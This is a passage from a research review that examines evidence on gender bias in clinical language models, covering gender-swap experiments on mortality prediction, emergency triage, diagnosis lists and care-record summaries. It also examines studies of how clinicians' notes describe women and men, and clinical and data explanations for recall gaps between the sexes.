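These results make gender words an unlikely cause of the recall gaps in the error comparisons. If the risk scores of the women who died were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, lowering every score by 0.6 points, the largest shift in the table, would push 0.6% of those women below the cut-off and reduce recall by 0.6 points. If their scores were five times as dense around the cut-off, recall would fall by 3 points. Both effects are too small to detect on the benchmark mortality test set, where the margin of error is about 10 points.

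The two kinds of evidence come from different models, which leaves a gap in the argument. Zhang and colleagues used nursing and physician notes from the first 48 hours, which may repeat "he" or "she" far more often than an admission note does. Van Aken and colleagues did not compare their predictions with what happened to the patients, because they thought the recorded outcomes might reflect biased care, so their study has no recall figures for women and men.

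Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, applied a similar design to large language models. They took the discharge summaries of 1,001 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV and kept only what the doctors knew at admission. They then asked eight models to predict death in hospital and length of stay, without training them on either task. About 70 of the patients (7%) died, which is far too few to compare recall between women and men, but the gender swap uses all 1,001 patients.

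The researchers also changed vital signs, one at a time. Raising a patient's heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute should raise the predicted risk, so the effects of changing vital signs can be used to judge how large a gender effect is. The models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionally they responded to the changes, and standard accuracy measures did not reveal these differences.

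### Triage scores from real emergency notes

The largest swap experiments concern emergency triage, in which a nurse scores each arriving patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the scores recorded by nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital (*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*). The model's input was structured data, such as blood pressure, and the nurses' notes in French. They trained it on half of 144,888 visits and tested it on the other half.

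A second language model rewrote each test record for the opposite sex. Two reviewers checked 750 of the rewrites and found no failures, although they disagreed about whether eight were complete.

The swap changed the predicted score in 8.4% of the Bordeaux pairs. The female version received the less urgent score in about 4.8% of pairs and the male version in about 3.7%, a difference of 1.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 1.3). Young and Matthews cite an earlier report of this work as finding about 2.1%. That matches the sum of the two effects in the Bordeaux data, which were 1.3 points for patients who were originally men and 0.8 for those who were originally women. The 1.1-point difference is the weighted average of these effects.

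Guerra-Adames and colleagues then trained and tested a model on emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, using discharge notes with the sections irrelevant at triage removed. Swapping the patient's gender changed 28.2% of the model's scores. The model rated the female version less urgent in about 15.2% of pairs and the male version less urgent in 13.0%, a difference of 2.2 percentage points.

In both countries, the female version scored slightly less urgent on average, by 0.011 of a level in Bordeaux and 0.022 in MIMIC-IV. Guerra-Adames and colleagues write that a shift of about 0.01 is unlikely to matter for any individual patient. They trained each model only once, so they cannot say how much the effect would vary between training runs.

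The researchers use the model mainly to study nurses' decisions. Its input included the triage nurse's sex. In records by female nurses, swapping the patient's gender shifted scores by 1.6 points for male patients and 1.0 for female patients, but in records by male nurses it had almost no effect. This supports using the model to study nurses, because random quirks of the model would be unlikely to vary with the nurse's sex in this way. However, male nurses handled only about a fifth of these records, so the estimate for them is less precise.

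A partial swap had a larger effect than a complete one. Changing only the sex field altered 31.9% of scores, and changing only the text altered 18.7%. For both men and women, changing only the field tended to make the score less urgent, and changing only the text tended to make it more urgent. A preference for one sex would have moved the two groups in opposite directions, so the more likely cause is that such records are unlike those the model was trained on, for example because the field is "male" while the note uses "she".

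### Triage scores from structured fields, and the problem of noise

Young and Matthews tested triage without clinical notes. They put structured fields from MIMIC-IV's emergency records, such as age, vital signs and medications, into a short standard text with a brief statement of the patient's complaint. MIMIC contains no names, so they invented a first name to fit each patient's gender and race. When they swapped the gender, they also changed the name. They collected 374,275 answers from five general-purpose models, using four prompts.

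One of these prompts, which they call "blind", leaves out the name, age and gender and replaces "he" and "she" with "they". It was meant to remedy bias, but it is also a useful control. The male and female versions of a record become the same text, so any difference between the two answers comes from inconsistency in the model's output. The table shows the percentage of 9,346 pairs in which the answers differed. The last two columns, calculated from the ratios that Young and Matthews report, split the changes under the ordinary prompt by direction.

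| Model | Changed, ordinary prompt | Changed, blind prompt | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

Young and Matthews attributed changes in up to 5% of pairs to chance and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They tested this assumption directly only for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 answers when asked the same question twice. The blind prompt suggests that 5% is far too low for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, which changed about as many answers, or more, when the two texts were identical as when they differed. The comparison is imperfect, because the blind prompt also removes age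 and a model may be less consistent when it has less information. Even so, the share of changed answers is evidence of sensitivity to gender and name only for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano.

The direction of the changes is again more informative than their number. DeepSeek treats women as less urgent, although its share of changed answers does not show this. It gave the female version the less urgent score more than twice as often as the male version, whereas under the blind prompt the two were equal. Among patients with chest pain, the female version was less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10. Gemini also rated the female version less urgent more often, most strongly for chest pain. Nemotron showed a slight imbalance in the other direction, and the imbalances for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral were small enough to be chance.

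In a further test, Young and Matthews replaced only the patient's first name with another of the same gender and race, which should not affect a triage decision. DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its answers, almost as many as the 11.0% it changed when they altered only the gender. Changing the name did not shift its answers in a consistent direction, but when only the gender changed, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent 1.57 times as often as the male version.

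*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* has the same problem. Clinicians wrote its 50 cases so that the patient's sex should not affect the first diagnoses a doctor would consider. The researchers had four models list five diagnoses for the male and female versions of each case, ten times each, and combined each set of ten lists into one. The combined lists for the two versions contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases. But the study did not compare two sets of lists for the same male patient, which would have shown how much of the difference was noise. The overlap between the lists for men and women also fell as the researchers increased the models' randomness, from 0.76 to 0.50 for OpenAI's model, where 1 means identical sets of diagnoses.

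### Diagnoses for 50 heart patients

*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* deals with noise by asking each question 100 times. The researchers took real notes about 50 consecutive cardiovascular patients from MIMIC-IV and made a male and a female version of each patient's notes. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the ten most likely diagnoses for each version, which gave 10,000 answers in total. They checked how high the patient's actual discharge diagnosis ranked in each answer.

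The rank of the correct diagnosis differed significantly between the two versions in 11 of the 50 cases. It was lower for the woman in eight and lower for the man in three, all three involving blood clots in the lungs or deep veins. If each difference were equally likely to favor either gender, at least eight of 11 would favor men about 11% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that gender words change GPT-4o's answers for some patients, but weak evidence that the changes usually harm women.

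The differences vary widely in size. An abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, had an average rank of 9.11 for the woman and 6.23 for the man. For coronary artery disease, the ranks were 3.06 and 3.03, a difference too small to matter to a doctor. In one heart attack case, they were 10.91 and 10.47. Because the list had only ten places, these averages mean that GPT-4o often left out the heart attack for both versions of the patient.

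The researchers also checked where anxiety or panic disorder ranked in the lists, because doctors sometimes mistake heart disease in women for anxiety. In four of the 11 cases, GPT-4o ranked these diagnoses higher for the woman. In a case of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the average rank was 6.48 for the woman and 8.06 for the man. The researchers did not run this comparison on the other 39 cases, so the result does not show how common the pattern is.

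### Summaries of long-term care records

Gender can also affect what a model writes about a patient. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on 617 real records from a London local authority, in which social workers describe the needs of older people. He had four models summarise male and female versions of each record. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024, and the other two were from 2019.

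Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference by gender in tone, topics or word choice, but Gemma's did. Gemma used physical health terms 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and mental health terms 3,623 and 3,351 times. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman found only 18 cases of invented illnesses among all the models' summaries, so the differences came mainly from omissions.

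A doctor who reads only the summary could underestimate how ill the woman is. The records are not from intensive care, though, and Rickman did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decisions.

The result for Llama 3 needs some caution because Llama 3 also corrected the original texts and wrote the gender-swapped versions. Rickman then discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. This kept the pairs comparable, but it may also have removed records that Llama 3 had handled differently for men and women.

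Rickman also tested three programs that score the tone of a text. He ran them on the original pairs, which differed only in gender, and one gave the male and female versions significantly different scores. He dropped that program because it would have shown bias in the summaries even if there had been none.

### Changing gender inside the model

Researchers can also leave the text alone and change the model's internal representation of the patient's gender. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model whose internal workings are open to inspection. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every word. The researchers used a technique called activation patching:

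1. Run the model on "The patient is Male" and save the numbers it computes for "Male" at one layer.
2. Run it on a request for an invented patient with multiple sclerosis, a disease for which it normally describes women 94% of the time.
3. During the second run, replace the numbers at the name of the disease with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the patient it describes is now a man.

In layer-by-layer tests, the effect was strongest in the middle of the model, at layer 18. Copying the numbers as they were rarely changed the patient's gender. Doubling them first made every patient a man and hardly reduced the quality of the text.

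They then applied a similar method to 1,000 real summaries of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, all about women with anxiety. They replaced the gendered words with neutral ones and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female numbers inserted than with the male ones. Stating the gender in the prompt gave almost the same difference, 3.6 points.

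The agreement between the two methods suggests that the change inside the model has much the same effect as changing the word. It also shows that gender can affect this prediction when the rest of the record stays the same. It does not show that the prediction is wrong, because doctors diagnose depression more often in women and the study had no record of which patients later developed it.

### What a swap can miss

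A swapped record can still contain traces of the original gender. Ahsan and colleagues repeated their experiment with numbers taken from the word "prostate" in "prostate cancer" instead of from "Male". When they scaled up the numbers, the model made every patient a man. The same numbers also changed "she" to "he" in ordinary sentences about nurses and secretaries, so the model treats "prostate" as a marker of maleness even outside medicine.

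Most researchers therefore leave out records with obvious traces of the patient's gender. Guerra-Adames and colleagues searched for word stems such as "prostat-" and "uter-", Rickman removed texts that mentioned a mastectomy, and Young and Matthews left 22 sex-linked cases out of their pairs. This avoids impossible patients, but the results don't cover people with those conditions. Van Aken and colleagues altered all 9,829 notes, so their female versions presumably include women with a history of prostate cancer. The swap removes only part of the information about gender from such notes, so the measured effect may be too small. Less obvious traces, such as a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to men, are harder to find with a word search.

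Some changes in the output are also medically correct. BioBERT lowered the probability of urinary tract disorders when van Aken and colleagues made the patient male, which is consistent with male anatomy. The largest difference in the GPT-4o study, for abdominal aortic aneurysm, may also be partly justified, because the condition is several times more common in men. A doctor who knew this would also rank it lower for a woman with the same symptoms, but a woman who had an aneurysm would still be harmed by the delay in diagnosis. Van Aken and colleagues argue that deciding which characteristics should count, and by how much, requires medical knowledge.

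Averages can hide changes for individual patients. CORe's average risk was 0.6 points higher for the male version, which could mean that every patient's risk rose by 0.6 points, or that one patient in ten gained 15 points and the rest lost one. The second pattern would move many more patients across a cut-off. Van Aken and colleagues give only averages for the effect of gender on predicted mortality, so their results fit either pattern. In the Bordeaux data, a net difference of 1.1 points came from changes in 8.4% of the pairs. If the patients who died were among those whose scores moved most, gender words could affect recall more than the averages suggest.

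A model automatically passes the gender-swap test if it receives the same input for the male and female versions of a record. Guerra-Adames and colleagues produced such a model by retraining their MIMIC-IV model on records with neutral wording and no sex field. The gap between men's and women's average scores fell from 0.033 of a level to 0.0005, and the model's agreement with the nurses' scores did not get worse. The retrained model could still make more mistakes for women if their notes contained less detail.

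## How clinicians write about women and men

If clinicians describe women and men differently, a model trained on their notes could learn the difference even after researchers delete every "he" and "she". Several groups have looked for such differences, mostly in MIMIC-III.

### Emotion words and body words

The largest of these studies, *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022), counted words in 1,851,281 MIMIC-III notes, which contain 502 million words. It used LIWC, a program with lists of words for categories such as emotion and the body, to calculate each category's share of a text. For example, LIWC counts "bad" as negative emotion, so the six-word sentence "The patient is in bad health" scores 16.67% for that category.

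Markowitz predicted that notes about men would contain more body words, and that notes about women would contain more emotion words and more impersonal pronouns such as "it" and "who", which he treats as a sign of distance. He also explored two measures without making a prediction. One counts "cognitive process" words such as "perhaps" and "determine". The other is an "analytic thinking" score from 0 to 100, which rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, adverbs and negations.

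The last column of the table converts his averages into word counts for a note of average length (271 words). These counts are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| Measure | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words | 2.13% | 2.15% | One more for women in every 18 notes |
| Negative emotion words | 1.39% | 1.41% | One more for women in every 18 notes |
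| Body words | 1.90% | 1.86% | One more for men in every 9 notes |
| Impersonal pronouns | 0.70% | 0.71% | One more for women in every 37 notes |
| Cognitive process words | 4.63% | 4.67% | One more for women in every 9 notes |
| Analytic thinking score | 92.88 | 92.80 | 0.08 points higher for men |

All six differences are statistically significant, and the three predictions were correct. Markowitz concludes that physicians focus more on women's emotions and more on men's "scientific and bodily diagnoses". The "scientific" part seems to be based on the analytic score, which differs by less than a tenth of a point between women and men.

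With 1.8 million notes, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more. Gender and ethnicity together explain between 0.002% and 0.06% of the variation in each measure. Of the 50 most common content words in notes about men, 48 are also among the 50 most common for women. The differences remain small across a patient's whole file, although Markowitz argues that everyday bias usually consists of small differences that add up. The database has about 40 notes per patient, so a typical woman's file would contain about two extra negative emotion words in nearly 11,000.

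### Illness, age and type of note

Markowitz's statistical model accounts for the patient, the hospital stay, the diagnosis, the author of the note and the patient's ethnicity, but not for age, severity of illness or type of note. The patient term keeps 40 notes about one person from counting as 40 independent observations, but it cannot remove differences in age or severity between women and men, because a patient's recorded gender is the same in every note.

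The type of unit could also affect how often notes mention body parts. Men make up a larger share of the patients in MIMIC-III's cardiac surgery recovery unit than in its medical ICU, and notes about surgical wounds presumably mention more body parts. The diagnosis term should account for some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

Markowitz calls the note writers physicians, although they included nurses and other staff. Several of his examples are reports on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). In one, LIWC counted "lead" as a cognitive process word, but here a lead is one of the standard views of the heart. The same report scored highly for words such as "probably" and "although" because the recording was poor. Markowitz interprets the higher count of these words for women as a sign that clinicians find their cases less familiar, but it could partly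 reflect how many electrocardiograms each group had and how clear they were.

The emotion category has a similar problem because it includes symptoms. LIWC counted "pain" and "grimacing" as negative emotion in a note about a man who had just undergone a heart valve replacement. Markowitz contrasts this with a note about a woman who was "extremely anxious" and crying. The nurse may simply have recorded what each patient did. Markowitz acknowledges that clinicians may be mirroring how patients express themselves, but he considers that a form of bias too.

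He also counts both more emotion words about women and fewer emotion words about Black and Asian patients as evidence of bias. He explains that the meaning depends on how medicine has treated each group. That may be true, but then the word counts alone cannot distinguish bias from a difference in illness.

### Doubt and stigma

Wording can also suggest that a clinician doubts a patient, as in "patient claims the pain is severe" rather than "patient has severe pain". *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), by Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues, covers 9,251 notes by 165 physicians at an outpatient practice. The researchers searched for quotation marks, for judgment words such as "claims" and "insists", and for "evidentials", which present a symptom as hearsay. Notes about women had 22% higher odds than notes about men of containing at least one quotation (95% interval 5% to 44%). The researchers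 found no difference between women and men in judgment words or evidentials.

Notes about women differed from notes about men on one of three measures, but later papers cite this result in conflicting ways. Markowitz writes that there were no gender differences, while Walker, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, cite it as evidence that notes about women contain more expressions of doubt.

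Walker and colleagues found the opposite pattern in intensive care. They searched the MIMIC-III notes of 11,630 patients for words that can express doubt, then used a classifier trained on human judgments to decide whether each sentence expressed doubt. Doubt markers appeared 1.25 times as often per note for men as for women (95% interval 1.11 to 1.42). Stigmatizing labels, such as "drug-seeking" and "noncompliant", were about equally common for men and women (ratio 1.02).

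The interval for doubt markers is probably too narrow. There were only about 1,050 markers; most patients had none, and one had 29. The published interval matches one calculated as if every marker were independent, but clinicians copy text from earlier notes, so one phrase expressing doubt can appear many times in a patient's file. Allowing for the reported spread of the counts widens the interval to roughly 1.03 to 1.5, so the difference between women and men may be very small.

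Illness may explain part of why doubt markers are more common in men's notes. Patients with a substance use disorder had 2.38 times the rate of doubt markers, and Irene Chen and colleagues found substance use more prominent in men's intensive-care notes. If 15% of the men and 7% of the women had such a disorder, consistent with the overall figure of 11.6%, this alone would make men's rate of doubt markers about 1.10 times women's. To produce a ratio of 1.25, nearly all the patients with the disorder would have to be men.

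The use of doubt markers also varied by profession. Nurses used them at 1.46 times the physicians' rate, and social workers at 5.27 times. If men's files contained more notes by social workers, they would contain more doubt markers even if every clinician wrote about women and men the same way.

Andrews, Shah and Cheng (2023) also used MIMIC-III in *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records*. They found little or no difference between women and men in four kinds of wording: evidential, judgmental, negative ("combative") and stigmatizing ("faking"). But 110 of 112 comparisons between combinations of race and gender failed their fairness test, and they conclude that studying gender alone hides injustice.

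Much of that contrast comes from the tests' different thresholds. For gender alone, the researchers accepted a ratio between groups as low as 0.8. For the combinations, they accepted only ratios between about 0.99 and 1.01, so a 2% difference would pass the first test and fail the second. The ranking of groups was also unstable. White patients fared worst in the full data, but Black women fared worst when the researchers sampled 500 records from each group.

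A follow-up, *See Me, Believe Me* (Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva, 2024), modelled whether a patient's notes fall in the top tenth for each kind of wording. The table converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means women had lower odds than men.

| Wording | Women against men, white adults under 65 | Women against men, Black or Latino adults under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.73 | 0.97 |
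| Judgmental | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Negative | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Stigmatizing | 1.10 | 1.03 |

Where gender makes a clear difference, women's notes contain less of this wording. Race matters more, and Black and Latino women have 56% to 89% higher odds of being in the top tenth for the wording than white women of the same age group. But these characteristics are of little use for predicting what an individual's notes contain. The models are 87% to 90% accurate, and always guessing that a patient is not in the top tenth would be about as accurate. When the researchers added marital status and insurance, gender no longer had a direct link to the wording, though some direct links for race and age remained.

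All these counts treat certain words as signs of disbelief. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, a study of 54,936 hospital admission notes, found such language in most of them. Doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years, and trainees learn to do so from senior doctors. "Denies chest pain" usually just records a patient's answer to a question, so a high count is not evidence of distrust. A difference between groups can still be meaningful, and the admission-note study found one for Black patients. *Sex differences in documented clinical features of memory clinic patients*, a study of 1,036 memory clinic letters, found no differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

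The gap is largest for patients whom a male-or-female field may misdescribe. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) used keywords such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" to find 366 MIMIC-IV notes about such patients, and compared them with 388 other notes. They found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the others. Much of the difference came from misgendering, such as "he" in a note about a transgender woman. Excluding misgendering, the 62.3% falls to 41.8%.

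Xue and colleagues adjusted for race, age and language but not for diagnosis. In Walker and colleagues' data, patients with mood disorders had about twice the usual rate of stigmatizing labels, so differences in psychiatric illness could explain some of the remaining gap. The keyword search finds only patients whose notes discuss their gender identity.

### A different hospital and decade

Associations in one hospital's notes may not hold elsewhere. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in ICU Notes Using Word-Embedding Neural Network Models*, Cobert, Mills and colleagues (2024) compared intensive-care notes from Beth Israel Deaconess (2001 to 2012) with notes from the University of California, San Francisco (2012 to 2022). They trained models that represent each word as a set of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. They then measured how close the numbers for racial and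 ethnic group words were to those for stigmatizing words.

In the Boston notes, words for Black patients were closer to words about violence than words for white patients were, but in the San Francisco notes they were further away. Cobert and colleagues did not study gender, and they cannot separate the effect of the hospital from that of the period because both changed together. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a gender association found in MIMIC-III exists in another hospital's notes, or in the same hospital's notes today.

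### What remains without names and pronouns

*Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (Minot, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a note reveals about the patient's gender by training classifiers to predict it. The classifiers were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for n2c2, a set of about 1,300 clinical documents. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

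| Text and training | BERT | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, 1 epoch | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 20 gendered words removed, 1 epoch | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 20 gendered words removed, 10 epochs | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Removing 20 hand-picked words from the notes seemed to erase gender after BERT had trained for one epoch, but after ten epochs it could predict gender from other clues. If women and men were equally common, a score of 0.88 would mean predicting gender correctly about 94% of the time, and 0.56 about 78%.

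On MIMIC-III, Minot and colleagues ranked words by how differently they were used in women's and men's notes. Pronouns came first, followed by family words such as "husband", "wife" and "daughter" and medical ones such as "hysterectomy", "scrotal" and "parathyroid". Removing the top 268 words reduced the classifier's score from above 0.9 to about 0.2. The score reached zero only when they removed the words that made up about 80% of the measured difference, which made many notes drastically shorter. The 0.2 may be too low, because the n2c2 result suggests that a classifier with more training might have scored higher. Removing words in this way is also a debiasing method.

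Diagnoses are weaker clues to a patient's sex than a word like "hysterectomy", but there are many of them. In Minot and colleagues' data, 56% of all patients are men, compared with 65% of those with coronary atherosclerosis and 39% of those with a urinary tract infection. A urinary tract infection therefore doubles the odds that the patient is a woman. Five independent clues of that strength would raise the probability from 44% to 96%, although real clues overlap and would raise it less. Drugs can also be clues. Finasteride, for example, suggests that the patient is a man because doctors prescribe it mainly for enlarged prostates.

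Writing style may also differ a little. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) reports more proper nouns and longer words in documentation about men, and more pronouns and slightly more hedging in documentation about women. This fits Markowitz's results, in which notes about men had a higher analytic score and notes about women had more words such as "perhaps".

Gender is even harder to remove in some languages, such as French, where a job title can reveal it. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) uses 958 French notes to study how models predict gender from social history. Three annotators had to agree on a neutral form for each occupation. The researchers also reduced each note to a list of facts, such as housing and tobacco use, accepting that this would lose some information.

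### From wording to errors

A model that can infer gender from a note may not use gender to predict death, and none of these studies compared a mortality model's errors for women and men. The nearest evidence is about race. Andrews, Shah and Cheng describe work by Adam and colleagues (2022), who removed race from patients' notes and found that models trained on those notes still made biased treatment recommendations.

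Andrews, Ohannessian and Zheleva tested whether wording affects a model's judgment by replacing phrases that expressed doubt or stigma in 24 MIMIC-III notes, for example changing "complains" to "expressed concerns about". They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about the original and edited versions. The edits did not change its diagnoses or whether it blamed the patient, but it described the edited cases as more urgent. This is weak evidence of any effect, because there were so few notes and the model's answers vary between runs.

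Wording differences between notes about women and men may be reversed in a language model. Soetan compared ClinicalBERT's word probabilities with word frequencies in the notes and found that most of the significant differences were reversed. To find out whether clinicians' wording causes a recall gap, researchers would need to train the same mortality model on original and reworded notes, then compare the share of deaths each version misses among women and among men.

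## Clinical and data explanations for the gaps

Wording is only one possible cause of a gap. Men also outnumber women in the data, the two groups come to intensive care with different illnesses, and doctors may diagnose, treat and document them differently. Zhang and colleagues did not try to separate the sources of bias in their models, so most of the evidence comes from other work, much of it clinical research without language models.

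### The male majority

Men make up 55% to 56% of the patients in Zhang and colleagues' data, so a model might do worse for women because it was trained on fewer of them. The error that comes from having too few examples shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

For recall, the relevant examples are the patients who died, 1,133 men and 967 women in the corrected figures. If the shortage of examples lowered recall among men by 10 points, it would lower recall among women by 10 × √(1,133/967) = 10.8 points, a gap of less than one point. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model trained on both sexes also learns about women's deaths from men's.

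The imbalance is larger for some diagnoses. For coronary atherosclerosis, the data include about 6,500 men and 3,500 women, and the same calculation gives a gap of nearly 4 points. That is still an upper estimate, because it assumes the model learns nothing about women from the data on men.

Zhang and colleagues' results for language also count against this explanation. About 83% of their patients spoke English, a much larger majority than men made up, but only two of the seven significant recall gaps by language favored English speakers.

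### Different illnesses, ages and severity

*Sex differences in the ICU patient population in Australia and New Zealand* (Modra, 2025) covers 1,450,782 intensive-care admissions from 2011 to 2020. Women made up 42.1% of them. After adjustment for diagnosis, severity and other factors, women and men were equally likely to die in hospital (odds ratio 0.99), but the results differed by diagnosis. The last two columns of the table, calculated from Modra's counts, show how the deaths of each sex were spread across diagnoses.

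| Reason for admission | Women among patients | Adjusted odds of death, women against men | Share of women's deaths | Share of men's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | 25.0% | 1.63 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Other heart and circulation | 37.1% | 1.07 | 22.4% | 26.8% |
| Trauma | 28.4% | 0.91 | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Sepsis | 45.0% | 0.94 | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| Lungs | 44.9% | 0.92 | 18.4% | 17.7% |
| Digestive system | 46.4% | 1.00 | 14.7% | 13.0% |
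| Brain and nerves | 48.1% | 1.00 | 15.8% | 12.8% |
| Metabolism, kidneys and blood | 47.7% | 0.87 | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Muscles, bones and skin | 50.1% | 0.89 | 2.4% | 1.9% |

Women fared much worse than men after heart surgery, but few patients of either sex died after it, so this difference can have little effect on a model's overall recall. Across all nine categories, only about 7% of deaths would have to move to another category for men's and women's deaths to have the same distribution. If a model's recall were 30 points higher in the categories that make up a larger share of men's deaths than of women's, the difference in illnesses would produce an overall recall gap of only about 2 points. The categories are broad, and Boston's patients may differ from these, but case mix would have to be far more uneven to produce a gap of 10 points.

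van Schaik, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality in the ICU*, provide a more direct test. Their model uses structured data from eICU, the database that covers many American hospitals. How well it ranked patients varied greatly with the diagnosis, from an AUROC of 0.82 for cardiac arrest to 0.96 for a dangerous complication of diabetes. For women and men, however, the AUROC was 0.922 and 0.925, and recall at a cut-off of 5% was 85.3% and 85.7%. Some diagnoses are much harder to predict from than others, but this barely affected the comparison between the sexes.

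Case mix helps to explain why death rates differ. Mahmood, Eldeirawi and Wahidi (2012), in *Association of gender with outcomes in critically ill patients*, compared 117,001 women and 144,254 men in American intensive care. Hospital mortality was 12.9% for women and 11.8% for men, a difference similar to the one in Boston. The women had higher severity scores on arrival, and 3.1% had a heart bypass operation, compared with 6.5% of the men. After adjustment for severity, age, other illnesses and several other factors, women and men had about equal odds of dying in intensive care.

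In *Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes*, Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied 303,875 intensive-care patients in Sweden. Within 30 days, 20.6% of the men and 19.5% of the women had died, but women had slightly higher odds of death than men of the same age and severity score (odds ratio 1.03). Women in their twenties had lower odds than men of the same age, and women's odds relative to men's were highest at age 66 (odds ratio 1.07).

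Modra also pooled 21 earlier studies with 505,138 patients. Women had higher adjusted odds of dying in intensive care (odds ratio 1.25), but the result did not hold when Modra varied the analysis, and only two of the studies had a low risk of bias. There is no stable difference between the sexes that a model trained in one hospital could safely apply in another.

### Severity scores

Zhang and colleagues' classifier receives three severity scores along with the text. If those scores understated how ill women are, the classifier could miss more of their deaths. Hägglöf and colleagues discuss the possibility that SAPS 3, a newer score from the same family as one of the three, understates women's illness. Its designers did not calibrate it separately for women and men, although it includes measurements that differ by sex, such as creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function.

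At the same age and score, women with sepsis had 1.16 times men's odds of death. If a man's risk were 20%, the matching woman's would be about 22.5%. The ratio was 1.42 for cardiac arrest, but 0.82 for bacterial pneumonia and 0.77 for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure. An error in the score that always favored men would not produce ratios both above and below 1.

Hägglöf and colleagues add that men received more intensive treatment than women with the same score. They would expect the opposite if the score understated women's illness. But this assumes that doctors treat patients according to how ill they are. If doctors undertreat women, the score could still understate women's illness. Across all patients the difference is small, since an odds ratio of 1.03 raises a 20% risk to 20.5%.

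### Late or missed diagnosis

Many clinical studies report that doctors recognize heart disease later in women than in men. *Artificial intelligence based prediction model of in-hospital mortality among females* (Loutati, Perel and colleagues, 2024) cites some of this research and describes 2,346 patients with heart attacks or unstable angina at a Jerusalem hospital. About 4.6% of the women and 2.0% of the men died there. Doctors opened a blocked artery within two hours for 40.4% of the women and 50.6% of the men.

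Those figures may reflect the type of heart attack more than any delay. The most urgent type, which doctors can recognize from an electrocardiogram, accounted for 43.7% of the women's cases and 54.6% of the men's. There were 92 urgent procedures for every 100 such heart attacks in women, and 93 in men. The women were also older, with a median age of 72 against 63, and the comparison of deaths does not adjust for age. *Sex differences in treatments and outcomes of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2024), a meta-analysis of patients whose hearts could not pump enough blood, also reports unadjusted death rates, of 40.8% for women and 35.9% for men.

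Modra offers evidence of a more general pattern, in which the sex that made up a small minority of patients with a diagnosis did worse. Patients with an illness less common in their sex also spent slightly longer in hospital before reaching intensive care. Modra suggests that doctors may recognize an illness sooner in the sex they expect to have it. Hägglöf and colleagues' results for sepsis and cardiac arrest fit this idea, but those for pneumonia and respiratory distress syndrome contradict it.

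If late recognition caused the recall gaps, the gaps should be more common when the model has only the first note, written before doctors have worked out the diagnosis. Amir and colleagues' rerun covered the first-note tasks and found few recall gaps. This is only limited evidence against late recognition, because the first-note tasks have fewer patients and weaker classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that women may have more complex combinations of illness, which would make any single disease harder to predict. They did not test this, and the only source they cite for it is a study of what patients spend on care for chronic conditions.

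As a rough check, adding up the rates of the 25 disease groups in their appendix gives an average of 3.94 diagnoses per woman and 3.99 per man, so women do not have more of these illnesses. In Modra's review, three of the four studies that compared overall burdens of chronic illness also found no difference, and the fourth found a slightly higher burden in men. Women's illnesses could still interact in more complicated ways, or include more conditions outside the 25 groups. Researchers could test the conjecture by comparing recall for women and men with the same number of diagnoses.

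### Billing codes as the right answer

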